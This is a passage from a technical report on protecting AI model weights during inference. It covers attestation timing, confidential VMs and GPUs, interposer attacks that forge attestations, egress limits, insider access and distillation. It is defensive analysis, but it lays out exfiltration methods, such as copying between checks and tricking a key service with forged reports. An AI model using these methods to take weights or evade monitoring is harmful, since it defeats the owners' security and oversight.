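| 60 seconds | 75 GB | 0% |
| 15 seconds | 19 GB | 0% |

Frequent checks therefore help a lot against an attacker who stays on the node, but they help less if the node stops reporting. Spina and colleagues recommend waiting two intervals before treating missing reports as a failure. With 60-second intervals, that gives an attacker time to take 150 GB. An attacker could also take a different 75 GB from each of 14 identical nodes at the same time.

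An attacker who can clean up quickly does even better. If checks happen at fixed times, the attacker could corrupt the kernel just after one check, copy for 40 seconds, repair the kernel before the next check, and do this 20 times. Thomas and colleagues exclude this speed and timing from their attacker model because, they argue, corrupting a kernel takes skill and therefore time. The first break-in probably does take time, but running a finished exploit again may take only seconds.

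Checking at unpredictable times is a good answer to this. If checks come at random, once a minute on average, the chance that none occurs during 800 seconds of copying is about 1 in 600,000, even if the attacker splits the copying into short sessions. But this works only if the attacker can't detect a check before the measurement begins. Malware that controls the kernel can detect the request and restore the kernel before LKIM reads it, so the measuring tool has to start from somewhere the kernel can't observe.

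The calculation also assumes that the check can detect the attack. In Thomas and colleagues' system, the tools inspect only the kernel's memory. If an attacker hijacks the inference server and makes it send out the weights it already holds, the kernel may stay intact, and the node could pass however often it is checked. If the decryption key is still in memory and the attacker already has the encrypted weights, they only need to copy the key, so even a check every second would probably come too late.

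## What confidential computing adds and what it leaves open

A check on a running node can find an intruder only after the intruder has had a chance to read the weights. A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects the weights before then, because an attacker elsewhere on the node gets only ciphertext, even if nobody notices the attack. With a TEE, the main thing to establish about the node is who can read the memory holding the weights, rather than what software the node booted.

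On an ordinary node, the weights in memory can be read by root, the kernel, the hypervisor if there is one, and sometimes a network card. With a TEE, only the software inside it should be able to read them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three properties of a TEE: even the operating system's kernel can't read its memory, debugging features don't work on it, and it can produce signed proof of the code it runs. Boot attestation already offers something like the third. The first two are new, and they allow the threat model to assume a much stronger attacker, who may control every machine, network and storage system outside the TEE.

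### A confidential virtual machine

For large models on NVIDIA GPUs, the TEE is normally a whole virtual machine. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the GPUs' confidential mode works only with a processor that supports Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, preferably in its newer form, SEV-SNP. TDX and SEV both create *confidential virtual machines*.

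The server's hypervisor starts a confidential virtual machine and gives it memory and processor time as usual. But the processor encrypts everything the machine writes to its private memory with a temporary key unique to that machine, and decrypts the data when the machine reads it back. Programs inside the machine can therefore run unmodified and read their data as plaintext. A hypervisor that dumps the private memory, including the page cache and the inference server's memory, gets ciphertext.

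Devices can't read the private memory either. To send data to a disk or network card, the virtual machine encrypts the data and then puts it in a shared buffer that the device can access.

### Extending the protection to the GPU

A GPU needs the plaintext weights, so the protection has to extend to it. NVIDIA first offered this with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and continued it in Blackwell, which includes the B200. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reconstructs how the H100 does it:

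1. The GPU starts firmware signed by NVIDIA and sets aside a *compute protected region* in its memory. A firewall blocks the host (everything on the server outside the virtual machine) from this region and from most of the GPU's control registers.
2. The GPU and its driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, agree on secret session keys.
3. The GPU signs an attestation report with 64 measurement records. Once a verifier has accepted it, the virtual machine can mark the GPU as ready for work.
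4. The driver encrypts each piece of the weights and puts it in a shared buffer. The GPU fetches the piece, decrypts it and stores it in the protected region.

The GPU also encrypts whatever leaves the region, and wipes its memory and keys before another customer can use the GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that confidential mode also turns off a hardware debugging port and the performance counters, and limits the management controller to basic data on the card's health.

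Models that need several GPUs also send data over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. Blackwell encrypts this traffic, but Hopper's eight-GPU mode does not. While a model serves requests, the traffic is mostly intermediate results rather than weights, so the lack of encryption on Hopper matters more for users' data than for the weights.

Whoever releases the decryption key needs evidence about both the virtual machine and the GPU. In *OpenPcc*, a third-party verifier checks the Intel quote and the H100's report and signs one token that covers both. The token also contains the virtual machine's public key, so users can encrypt their requests to that machine.

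### Is the GPU's memory encrypted?

Sources disagree on whether confidential computing encrypts model weights in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that the weights stay encrypted there, and *OpenPcc* also describes the memory as encrypted. According to *CloakLM* (2026), Hopper and Blackwell control access to the GPU's main memory but do not encrypt it, because the GPU reads the weights on every pass through the model and encryption would slow each read.

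*CloakLM* is probably right about the large data-centre GPUs. Asad and Grunseid say they did not audit any security property, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* also describes data in H100 memory as plaintext. In its release notes, NVIDIA (2025) says that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell encrypts traffic to its external memory chips, but does not say this about the B200. The difference makes sense because an attacker can reach separate chips on a circuit board more easily than memory inside the processor's package.

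Against an attacker limited to software, working access control protects as well as encryption. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* tested access control on one H100 by reading all 16 MB of register space that the host can address. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 fields returned values, and NVIDIA has not documented what most of its registers do. The paper also found that the driver encrypts the content of commands to the GPU but leaves much of the metadata readable. An attacker on the host could see when commands were sent and perhaps reorder, repeat or drop some of them. The time a transfer took could also reveal its size.

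None of these findings exposed weights, but the researchers could not assess the transfers made by CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, because important parts of it are closed source.

### The performance cost on Blackwell

Measurements by Asad and Grunseid (June 2026) suggest that performance overhead is no longer a good reason to avoid confidential computing for inference. They ran each test twice on a server with Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200 GPUs, once with the GPUs in confidential mode and a TDX virtual machine, and once with neither. Everything else, including the disks and GPUs, stayed the same.

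| Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | about 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | about 3% |
| One GPU, tuned software | under 1% |
| One GPU, standard software in an unfavourable mode | 35% to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

The GPU computes at full speed with or without confidential mode, so the large slowdowns come from communication. Each command to the GPU takes about 16 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 3.5 normally, and standard inference software sends many small commands. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long. Combining the commands into one reduced this to 1.04 times. Training slows down more than inference because the GPUs exchange much more data, all of it encrypted.

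A company that needs 1,000 GPUs to serve a model would need about 31 more at a 3% loss, but about 540 more at a 35% loss. Loading the weights is not a serious obstacle either, because encrypted transfers run at about 10 GB per second per GPU. Eight GPUs working in parallel could receive a 1 TB model in about 13 seconds.

The authors work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from a low figure. NVIDIA reports similar losses of 1.0% to 7.5% for a 397-billion-parameter model on the newer B300, but it has the same interest. Neither test covers models split across several servers. Those models could run slower because direct transfers between a network card and GPU memory are incompatible with confidential mode, according to NVIDIA's 2025 release notes.

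### Which premises become stronger

The argument from a clean boot to secure weights has six premises. Confidential computing adds the most support to the last one, that no route to the weights bypasses the approved software.

| What the attacker controls | Ordinary node | Confidential virtual machine and GPU |
|---|---|---|
| The host's kernel or hypervisor | Reads the weights | Gets ciphertext |
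| The management controller | Can interfere with the GPU's configuration and firmware | Gets basic health data from the GPU |
| A network card, with the IOMMU off | Reads main memory | Gets no plaintext |
| A probe on the memory modules | Reads main memory | Gets ciphertext, but may recover keys from it |
| The kernel beneath the inference server | Reads the weights | Reads the weights |
| The inference server | Reads the weights | Reads the weights |

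The first row matters a lot to anyone who rents servers. In the break-in at South Korea's National AI Data Center, some of the hypervisors contained malicious code. If the customers had used confidential virtual machines, that code could still have shut down their servers but should not have been able to read their memory.

Confidential computing also strengthens the premise that unaltered software gives the weights only to authorised parties, because a cloud provider's administrators can't read the weights from the host, whatever the provider's own access rules allow. It adds a little support to the premise about what the measurements cover, because the evidence then includes the GPU's firmware. Whether the measurements cover the inference server still depends on how the operator builds the image.

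The other two premises about software, that it has no exploitable flaws and that nothing has changed since boot, now have to hold only for the software inside the TEE. A flaw in the host's kernel therefore no longer exposes the weights by itself. But the software inside the TEE could still have exploitable flaws or have changed since boot.

### An attacker inside the TEE

The attestation of a confidential virtual machine normally contains measurements from its launch, so it is also a snapshot. Suppose node B, whose attacker broke in through a malformed request to the inference server, had used a confidential virtual machine. The server would have been inside the TEE, and the request would have arrived over a connection that the TEE has to allow. The processor decrypts memory for any software in the virtual machine that has access to it, so after using a second flaw to become root there, the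 attacker could read the plaintext weights, and the launch measurements would still match.

The GPU's protections would not help either. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* points out that the virtual machine has full rights to configure the GPU, so an attacker who controls the virtual machine undermines the security of both.

How likely a break-in is depends on the software inside the trusted execution environment (TEE). Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the whole virtual machine is the TEE, attackers can also target its operating system and services, which a smaller TEE would avoid. If the machine runs an ordinary Linux image, attackers can become root inside the TEE through the same flaws they use on ordinary nodes. A locked-down image is still worth building because it makes a break-in through the inference server harder, while the TEE keeps out attackers who control the host.

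### Systemic and introduced risks

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the risks of confidential inference into two groups. *Systemic* risks come from the technology the system relies on, such as the processor or the hypervisor. *Introduced* risks come from the way a company designs, builds and configures its own system, and would exist even if the underlying technology were sound.

The break-in through the inference server is an introduced risk. Others are less obvious:

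- A TEE needs programs that fetch keys, look up network addresses and set up encrypted connections. Their traffic passes through the host, so an attacker there can pose as the outside service and send malformed replies that exploit a bug.
- The list of outside services that the TEE may contact can be too long or out of date, which leaves an attacker a way to send data out.
- An operator may allow the TEE to start in debug mode, in which an attacker can monitor it. If the key is available in that mode, the attacker can probably decrypt the weights outside the TEE as well.
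- An attacker who controls the machine that builds the image can add malicious code before anyone measures it.

NVIDIA's release notes contain an example of a risky configuration. In normal confidential mode, a GPU accepts work only after somebody marks it as ready, which is supposed to follow a successful attestation. In developer mode, which leaves the performance counters on, the GPU is already marked as ready. Attestation would fail in developer mode, but an operator who skipped it might not notice the mistake.

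A company can do a lot to reduce introduced risks. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend removing every unnecessary component from the image and letting all parties inspect its source code. They also recommend *reproducible builds*, in which several parties build the image independently and check that the results are identical. This check would expose a compromised build machine, unless every party's machine were compromised in the same way. It would not reveal a bug in the source code, because every party's image would contain the same bug.

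Systemic risks are harder for the company to control. They include flaws in the processor's or GPU's isolation, tampering at a supplier, and advances in breaking encryption. The company can install patches quickly and pay experts to look for flaws, but it can't redesign the processor. The list also includes an attacker stealing a key used to sign attestations, which researchers have since done on real hardware.

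### Physical attacks on encrypted memory

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an *interposer*, a small circuit board placed between a server's memory and its processor. WireTap and Battering RAM work on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail works on DDR5, which newer servers use. SGX, in the table, is an Intel technology that protects individual programs rather than virtual machines.

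| Attack | Equipment cost | Technologies affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX | Extracted a key that signs attestations |
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Read protected memory; could also corrupt or replay it |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Extracted keys that allow forged Intel attestations, and signing keys from a virtual machine on AMD |

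The equipment for these attacks can be cheap. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note that earlier work put its price at about $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. The WireTap attack also used second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*.

Battering RAM is a hardware attack that illustrates the problem with boot-time checks. The researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), say the interposer "turns malicious" only later, at the flip of a switch. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where much of the work took place, says the attack leaves no trace.

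TEE.fail is the most important of the three for AI servers because it breaks TDX. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system kernel. The attack takes about three minutes, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025). Chuang and colleagues took the key from a machine that Intel's attestation service rated as fully up to date, and could then sign false TDX reports on any processor. They also passed NVIDIA's check while running the workload without a TEE, by presenting an NVIDIA GPU attestation from a different computer as their own.

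This makes the attack a much greater threat to model weights than reading one server's memory. Suppose a KMS releases the weights' key to any up-to-date Intel processor that reports the approved software. A thief could buy a suitable server, extract its attestation key at home, and use a forged report to make the KMS send the weights' key to an unprotected machine. The thief would still need the encrypted weights, but would not have to enter the company's data centre.

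An inventory of processors is a good defence against this version. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only specific processors known to be in secure places. A thief would then have to get the attestation key from one of those processors, which is much harder in a guarded building. *TEE Anchor* also emphasises that these attacks require someone to install a device in the machine. But KU Leuven names data-centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible means of access, and a national intelligence agency might be able to use either.

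All three attacks exploit the fact that server processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore learn from repetitions, and the processor can accept old ciphertext as current. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers resisted such attacks by varying the encryption with every write. Intel dropped that protection from its server design partly to increase the amount of memory it could encrypt from 512 MB to 1 TB. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that an update to existing processors can't fix the problem. *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic as of 2026.

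The processor makers do not plan a mitigation for this attack. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. It lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as platforms the research covers, and the server in Asad and Grunseid's Blackwell benchmark has Xeon 6 processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company does not plan any mitigations because physical attacks of this kind are out of scope.

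NVIDIA's position is harder to reconcile with these replies. In their NVIDIA paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur include the goal that interposers on PCIe or DDR memory cannot leak data or code, and they exclude only "sophisticated physical attacks". But they leave the protection of main memory to the processor makers, who exclude interposer attacks. A customer who read only NVIDIA's paper could reasonably expect protection that the complete system does not provide.

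An attacker can sometimes forge an attestation without physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Milan is an older generation, so an operator can avoid this attack by refusing to release decryption keys to Milan machines. But checking machines against an inventory would not help if an attacker had already taken the secret from a listed machine.

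### Blackwell's dependence on the processor

TEE.fail attacked the processor's memory, not the GPU's, but still defeated the check on the GPU. The underlying weakness is that Blackwell GPUs depend on a TEE in the main processor for memory isolation and code verification and do not control these themselves, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI systems from the most capable states. The draft also notes that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

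A GPU could in principle protect the weights without relying on the main processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which only the GPU or other AI chip can obtain the decryption key, after proving its state. The main processor passes along ciphertext that it can't read, so breaking TDX would not expose the weights. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that also removes the main processor from the trusted part of the system.

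Even this would not stop an attacker from misusing authorised code. Thiergart and colleagues warn of *composition attacks*, in which an attacker combines individually permitted operations to send out the weights. Current chips have no mechanism to prevent this. Ascend-CC addresses it by attesting the sequence of tasks as well as the individual programs. Another option is to allow only a few large GPU programs that reviewers have verified can't leak data, alone or in combination. This needs no new hardware, but makes the inference software harder to write.

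NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes Vera Rubin NVL72, a system from the generation after Blackwell that extends the protected area to 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one confidential domain. Protecting the CPUs still matters as much as protecting the GPUs if they handle plaintext weights too. Thiergart and colleagues advise AI companies to discuss their requirements with chip makers while a chip is still being designed, because new security hardware takes years to develop.

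## What else a claim of weight security must show

Even a TEE that works perfectly protects only the copy of the weights inside it. A thief may be able to get another copy from a backup, a researcher with read access, or another company's data centre. An operator that claims a node's weights are secure therefore has to say what it is protecting, from whom, for how long and against which methods of theft.

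### Making the claim testable

"The weights on this node are secure" is too vague to test. If an intelligence agency stole the weights after three years by bribing an engineer, the operator could reply that it had never meant intelligence agencies, or bribery, or the third year. To prevent this, the operator has to settle four things in advance:

- the asset, including how much of the weights a thief would need;
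- the attacker, with their budget, skills and any access they start with;
- the period, which should last as long as the model would be valuable or dangerous to a thief;
- the routes by which the attacker might get the weights.

A claim of weight security must define carefully what is being protected, because an attacker may need only part of the weights. The US research organisation RAND points out in its 2024 report on protecting model weights that models still perform decently with 4 bits per weight. RAND adds that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities, because many models consist partly of separate "experts" that handle different inputs.

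Which methods of theft matter depends on the attacker. RAND interviewed 32 experts and, with their help, listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. It judged that eight were probably feasible only for the kind of operation that leading state hacking organisations carry out. The experts disagreed more about what the strongest attackers can do than about what weaker ones can, so a claim of security against intelligence agencies rests on less certain evidence.

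With all four settled, the claim might read as follows (the figures are only examples):

*Between 1 January and 31 December, a criminal hacking group with $1 million and the help of one employee cannot obtain enough of model M's weights to reach 90% of its score on an agreed test. This covers attacks on node N through its software, hardware or staff, and attempts to steal the key or another copy.*

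A red team, a group of experts hired to attack the system, can try to refute the claim. The operator could replace the weights with a harmless file of the same size and give the team the same money and starting access as the attacker. RAND also recommends giving such a team employee credentials and the system's design and code. The claim is false if the team gets enough of the file out, and more credible if it fails, although another team might have succeeded.

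Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the company's security measures for a new model, contains a claim fairly close to this form. The asset is the model's weights. The attackers include criminal groups, corporate spies and employees without access to systems that process the weights, but not states that specifically target the company. Anthropic lists six routes, including employees' devices, suppliers and physical attacks. The standard is less precise. The company must be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft, but the standard does not specify a period or define a usable copy.

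### An assurance case for one inference node

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that divides a claim into sub-claims and gives evidence for each. For the claim about node N, it could have eight sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Suitable evidence | Does boot attestation count? |
|---|---|---|
| Boot state: the node started only approved software | Clean quote, inventory of TPMs, complete reference values | Fully |
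| Runtime control: the attacker cannot take over the software after start-up | Patch records, locked-down image, runtime checks, red-team results | Partly |
| Memory exposure: only the inference software can read plaintext weights | TEE and GPU attestation, IOMMU settings, checks for swap and crash dumps | Partly |
| Key handling: only approved nodes get the key, and they erase it after loading | KMS policy and log, tests that other nodes get no key | Partly |
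| Data leaving the node: too little can leave to make a usable copy | Hardware limit, list of all connections, attempts to send data out | Not at all |
| Physical access: nobody can attach equipment or remove parts unnoticed | Guards, entry logs, hardware inspections | Not at all |
| Authorised people: no single person can copy the weights | Access list, two-person approval, logs | Not at all |
| Copies elsewhere: every other copy has equally good protection | Inventory of copies, searches for stray ones, audits of partners | Not at all |

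"Fully" applies only if the quote comes from this node and the measurements cover everything the node loaded at start-up. In the "partly" rows, a quote can show that the node started a patched kernel or reserved memory for crash dumps, and a KMS can use the quote to refuse a key to the wrong software. A quote could also reveal some physical tampering, such as a changed boot disk, but the table lists that under boot state.

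An operator can use the case to decide what to improve. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has a 10% chance per year of taking over the node, and a 2% chance of then getting past the limit on outgoing data. The chance of theft by this route is 10% × 2% = 0.2% per year. Suppose there is also a 3% chance per year that someone steals a less protected copy elsewhere. The total chance of theft is then about 3.2%. Halving the chance of a takeover reduces it only to about 3.1%, while halving the risk to the other copy reduces it to about 1.7%.

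Multiplying the 10% by the 2% is valid only if 2% is the chance of beating the limit after a takeover. If the same administrator account controls both the node and the network equipment, one stolen password could defeat both defences. RAND recommends independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. It also recommends testing each layer separately.

### Limiting how much data can leave

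An *egress limit* caps how much data can leave a system in a given time. Of the measures in the table, it does the most to make up for a failure of runtime security. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, an attacker can't have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever the method of attack.

RAND describes a server that holds the weights and has two connections. Researchers use one to upload code and data, and the server returns results through the other at no more than 400 KB per hour. The shortest time to steal the weights is then

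time = data needed ÷ permitted rate.

For a 1 TB model, that is 1,000,000,000 KB ÷ 400 KB per hour = 2.5 million hours, or about 285 years. (RAND also describes the rate as about 100 bits per second, but 400 KB per hour is about 890 bits, or 111 bytes, per second.)

A thief who needs only a quarter of the weights, at half the precision, has to take an eighth of the data, or 125 GB. This reduces the time to about 36 years, which is still much longer than most models are likely to stay valuable. The table compares other limits that RAND gives as examples for different settings:

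| Limit on outgoing data | Time to take 1 TB | Time to take 125 GB |
|---|---|---|
| None, on a 10 Gb/s link | 13 minutes | under 2 minutes |
| 50 GB a month | 20 months | 2.5 months |
| 5% of the model's size a year | 20 years | 2.5 years |
| 1% of the model's size a year | 100 years | 12.5 years |
| 400 KB an hour | 285 years | 36 years |

The 50 GB limit is for a network with no outside connections, where several people must approve anything that leaves. Without that approval, the limit would be too high for a model of this size.

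A thief may need even less than an eighth. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, shrank a small model's weights about 16-fold with little loss of performance. RAND advises operators to assume that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of their size in memory, and preferably less.

### Why the limit helps after a break-in

An attacker who takes over a node's kernel can read all the weights in its memory, with or without an egress limit. But with a limit of 400 KB per hour, the attacker could send out at most 134 MB in 14 days, the median time between a break-in and its discovery in Mandiant's figures for 2025. That is about 0.013% of a 1 TB model.

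The limit also makes reboots and runtime checks more useful, because each one is another chance to interrupt a theft that takes years. But the attacker can keep the data from one break-in and add to it in the next, so the operator has to consider how much data could leave in total over the model's lifetime.

Equipment outside the node has to enforce the limit, because an attacker with root access can turn off any limit in the node's own software. RAND suggests hardware such as cables with limited bandwidth. Thiergart and colleagues require a physical cap in their draft standard, so that the limit holds even if nobody detects the attempted theft and the other defences fail.

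The limit must also apply to the total across every connection, including those for storage, logs and the management controller, because small allowances can add up quickly. RAND suggests that approved researchers could each have 1 GB of output a month, with a cap of, say, 50 accounts. Someone who controlled all 50 could take 50 GB a month, or 60% of a 1 TB model in a year. The same passage suggests a total of less than 1% a year, so the operator would also need a much lower shared limit.

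The encrypted weights have to be behind the limit too. Otherwise, an attacker on the node only has to send out the decryption key.

An operator can test all this directly. RAND recommends running software that keeps trying to copy itself and contact an outside address from inside the protected area. It also recommends having a team start at the server and search for ways to get data out. These tests are better evidence than a network diagram because they can reveal connections the operator has forgotten.

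### Egress limits on a public service

The main difficulty with egress limits is that a busy public model has to send out much more than 400 KB per hour. A node that produces 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, at 4 bytes each, sends out 72 MB per hour. At this rate, 1 TB would take about 19 months to leave and 125 GB about ten weeks. If 1,000 such nodes serve the same model, together they send out 1 TB in about 14 hours.

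An attacker who controlled all 1,000 nodes could therefore steal the weights without exceeding the service's normal traffic. Users would notice if weights replaced their answers, but might not notice if the attacker used only a small share of the traffic. The limit still slows the theft, but the operator needs monitoring to detect it.

An operator can tighten the limit by sending less data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* notes that text is extremely compressible, while weights are generally harder to compress, so an operator who compresses the answers can set a lower limit. The paper also proposes keeping the most capable model behind a less capable one. The most capable model would answer questions in a limited number of bits, and the less capable one would write the full text for the user. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning text from its answers before they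 leave the protected area.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a bandwidth limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and that other controls are necessary if they aren't. Their rules also require transfers above the limit to travel on encrypted physical media, which may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

Anthropic says that by May 2025 it had "preliminary" limits on egress bandwidth from the environments that hold its weights, though it considered them more experimental than its other measures. It expected to lower the limits until even an attacker who had otherwise badly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected. The company also benefited early on from having to work out which data was leaving its systems and how.

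Anthropic's account is good evidence that a large AI company can introduce such limits while serving customers. But it does not give the rate, so an outsider can't use it to calculate how long a theft would take.

### People with permission to use the weights

A network egress limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building, and a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold 1 TB. For highly sensitive servers, RAND recommends banning phones, laptops and USB sticks nearby, and removing or blocking the servers' unused ports.

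Some employees need access to the weights for their work. RAND suggests limiting how many people have each kind of access:

- 100 people may run their own code on the weights, with a limit on the output;
- 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network;
- 20 may make copies.

Most people can use the model through an interface that doesn't let them read its weights, but such interfaces are hard to design. Even with a function that returns only a single weight, someone could copy the whole model by calling it repeatedly. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work gives its users full access to the weights, so researchers would have to change their tools.

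Two-person approval makes it harder for one employee, or a thief with one employee's account, to misuse access to the weights. At Anthropic, anyone who needs the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval for temporary access. This is a substantial obstacle, but two employees could collude, and an honest colleague could approve a false reason that sounds plausible.

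Anthropic's standard also doesn't cover theft by insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights, and these are the people best placed to steal them. Thiergart and colleagues require a specially vetted custodian to take part in approving operations on the weights. They leave open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

### Copies on other machines

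A company may keep copies of the weights for training, research, internal use and its public service, and a customer may run another copy on its own premises. A thief can target the least protected copy. RAND recommends keeping the weights in a few centrally managed places and requiring several people, including a senior executive, to approve each new full copy. Organisations with less strict protection should at least search their networks regularly for copies that break the rules.

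Copies of the weights on rented servers are harder to assess because the model's owner doesn't run the building or employ the staff. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post about the company's safety policy, argues that Anthropic's weights can be no more secure than its computing providers. The policy promises protection against corporate espionage teams, which the post says include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

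The first part of the argument is sound if a provider's staff or systems can access plaintext weights or their key. Their level of access depends on defences such as confidential computing. Anthropic says its partners must have security controls equivalent to its own, including code review by several people, protection against insiders and penetration tests. For an assurance case, an independent audit of those controls would be stronger evidence than the requirement itself.

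If someone steals a copy of the weights, a hidden watermark could help the owner identify which copy was taken. Brown and colleagues embedded a code for the time and place of origin in part of a small model's weights, and could still read it after further training. They did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. A watermark can help an owner fix the weakness that allowed the theft and take legal action, but only after the weights have been stolen.

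### Leakage through the model's answers

A model can also leak through the answers it gives to ordinary users. In *distillation*, someone trains another model on the answers. In *extraction*, they use the answers to work out some of the weights. Neither requires a break-in, so both can happen even when every node has a clean attestation, a working TEE and an honest administrator.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, so a per-account limit would have to be very low to prevent such an attack.

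Protecting the weights is still useful even if someone can distill the model. A distilled model has different weights, and Brown and colleagues note that it typically performs significantly worse than the original. The owner can also respond to distillation by blocking accounts and changing what the model reveals, but can't revoke a stolen copy.

Distillation therefore doesn't refute the claim about node N, which is about a copy of the weights, but it would refute a broader claim that nobody can obtain the model's abilities. To make that claim, a company has to include the model's outputs in the asset, as Thiergart and colleagues do, and add a sub-claim about users.

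Extraction is a more direct challenge because it recovers actual weights. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered the exact final layer of a model by sending it queries. One layer is much less than a usable copy, but the result shows that part of the weights can leak. The experts RAND consulted agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks is very uncertain, so an operator can't safely leave extraction out of a case for weight security.

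Most defences against both are in the service around the model. RAND recommends limiting how fast each account can use the model, looking for suspicious patterns within and across accounts, and making small random changes to the outputs. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. For a campaign of 16 million exchanges, that would leave between 160,000 and 1.6 million.

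## How weight-security frameworks use attestation

Customers, investors and governments often prefer to measure an operator's own assurance case against a published framework. The two most detailed frameworks for model weights are RAND's five security levels and the draft SL5 standard. Both include some protection for the start-up process and separate measures for a running machine. Neither treats a clean boot as proof that the weights are secure afterwards, although a few sentences in the SL5 standard and related documents come close to doing so.

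### RAND's five levels

In its 2024 report, RAND describes five sets of security measures, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the one before. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. The table lists the measures most relevant to the software on a machine.

| Level | Attacker | Measures for the machine's software |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Modern devices with a root of trust, such as a TPM |
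| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Monitoring of security settings; security updates on production systems within 21 days |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, corporate spies, insiders | Frequent comparison with a reference image; critical updates within 7 days |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Confidential computing; automatic checks on every device before it joins the network |
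| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Formal verification of key hardware; complete isolation of stored weights |

RAND lists the TPM at SL1, along with passwords of about eight characters and screens that lock after a minute. It includes the TPM because such hardware makes malicious code harder to run. A company can meet this requirement by buying the right machines, even if it never requests a quote from them. An operator that checks quotes and releases keys only to nodes that pass therefore does more than SL1 requires. But it can't claim a high level for this, because the TPM is one of roughly two dozen measures meant to stop amateurs.

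At SL3, RAND adds a check on software in use. The security team keeps a read-only, hashed "gold image" of all software that matters to the weights' security and frequently compares the working copies with it. This can cover the inference server and other programs that load after the boot measurements end. RAND does not specify whether the comparison should include programs in memory or only files on disk. A comparison of files alone would miss an attacker who changes nothing on disk, like the one who broke into node B through a malformed request.

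RAND lists "frequent compromise assessment", a search for signs of intruders, as a separate SL3 measure. That makes sense because an intruder can be present even when every file matches the gold image.

At SL3, RAND also advises defenders to expect attackers with unexpected access or abilities, including *zero-days*, flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. An operator who accepts this can't also assume that approved software has no exploitable flaws. At SL3 and above, therefore, even a perfect attestation of a clean boot doesn't show that the weights are secure under RAND's own assumptions.

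The update deadlines leave a similar gap. Ubuntu announced a fix for one of its kernels for NVIDIA systems 26 days after a working exploit for the Linux flaw Copy Fail was published. An operator that installed the fix seven days after the announcement would have met the SL3 deadline but been exposed for 33 days, unless it had applied a workaround in the meantime. Boot attestation helps enforce the deadline, because a KMS can withhold keys from any node that still boots the old kernel, but it can't make the fix arrive sooner.

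### The conditions for confidential computing at SL4

At SL4, RAND no longer accepts software assurances at the points that matter most for security and asks for hardware enforcement instead. This counts against relying on an ordinary boot attestation because, although the TPM is hardware, its quote describes a kernel and other software that then have to protect the weights by themselves.

RAND's answer for weights in use is confidential computing "when available". The experts it consulted overwhelmingly agreed on its importance, although in mid-2024 they did not consider it ready for production. RAND warns that the technology can serve many purposes, and sets three conditions for using it to keep weights confidential:

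- The TEE protects against physical attacks.
- A key generated inside the TEE, and stored only there, encrypts the weights.
- The TEE runs only prespecified, audited and signed code. This code decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs only the model's response. It can't output the weights, their key or anything else.

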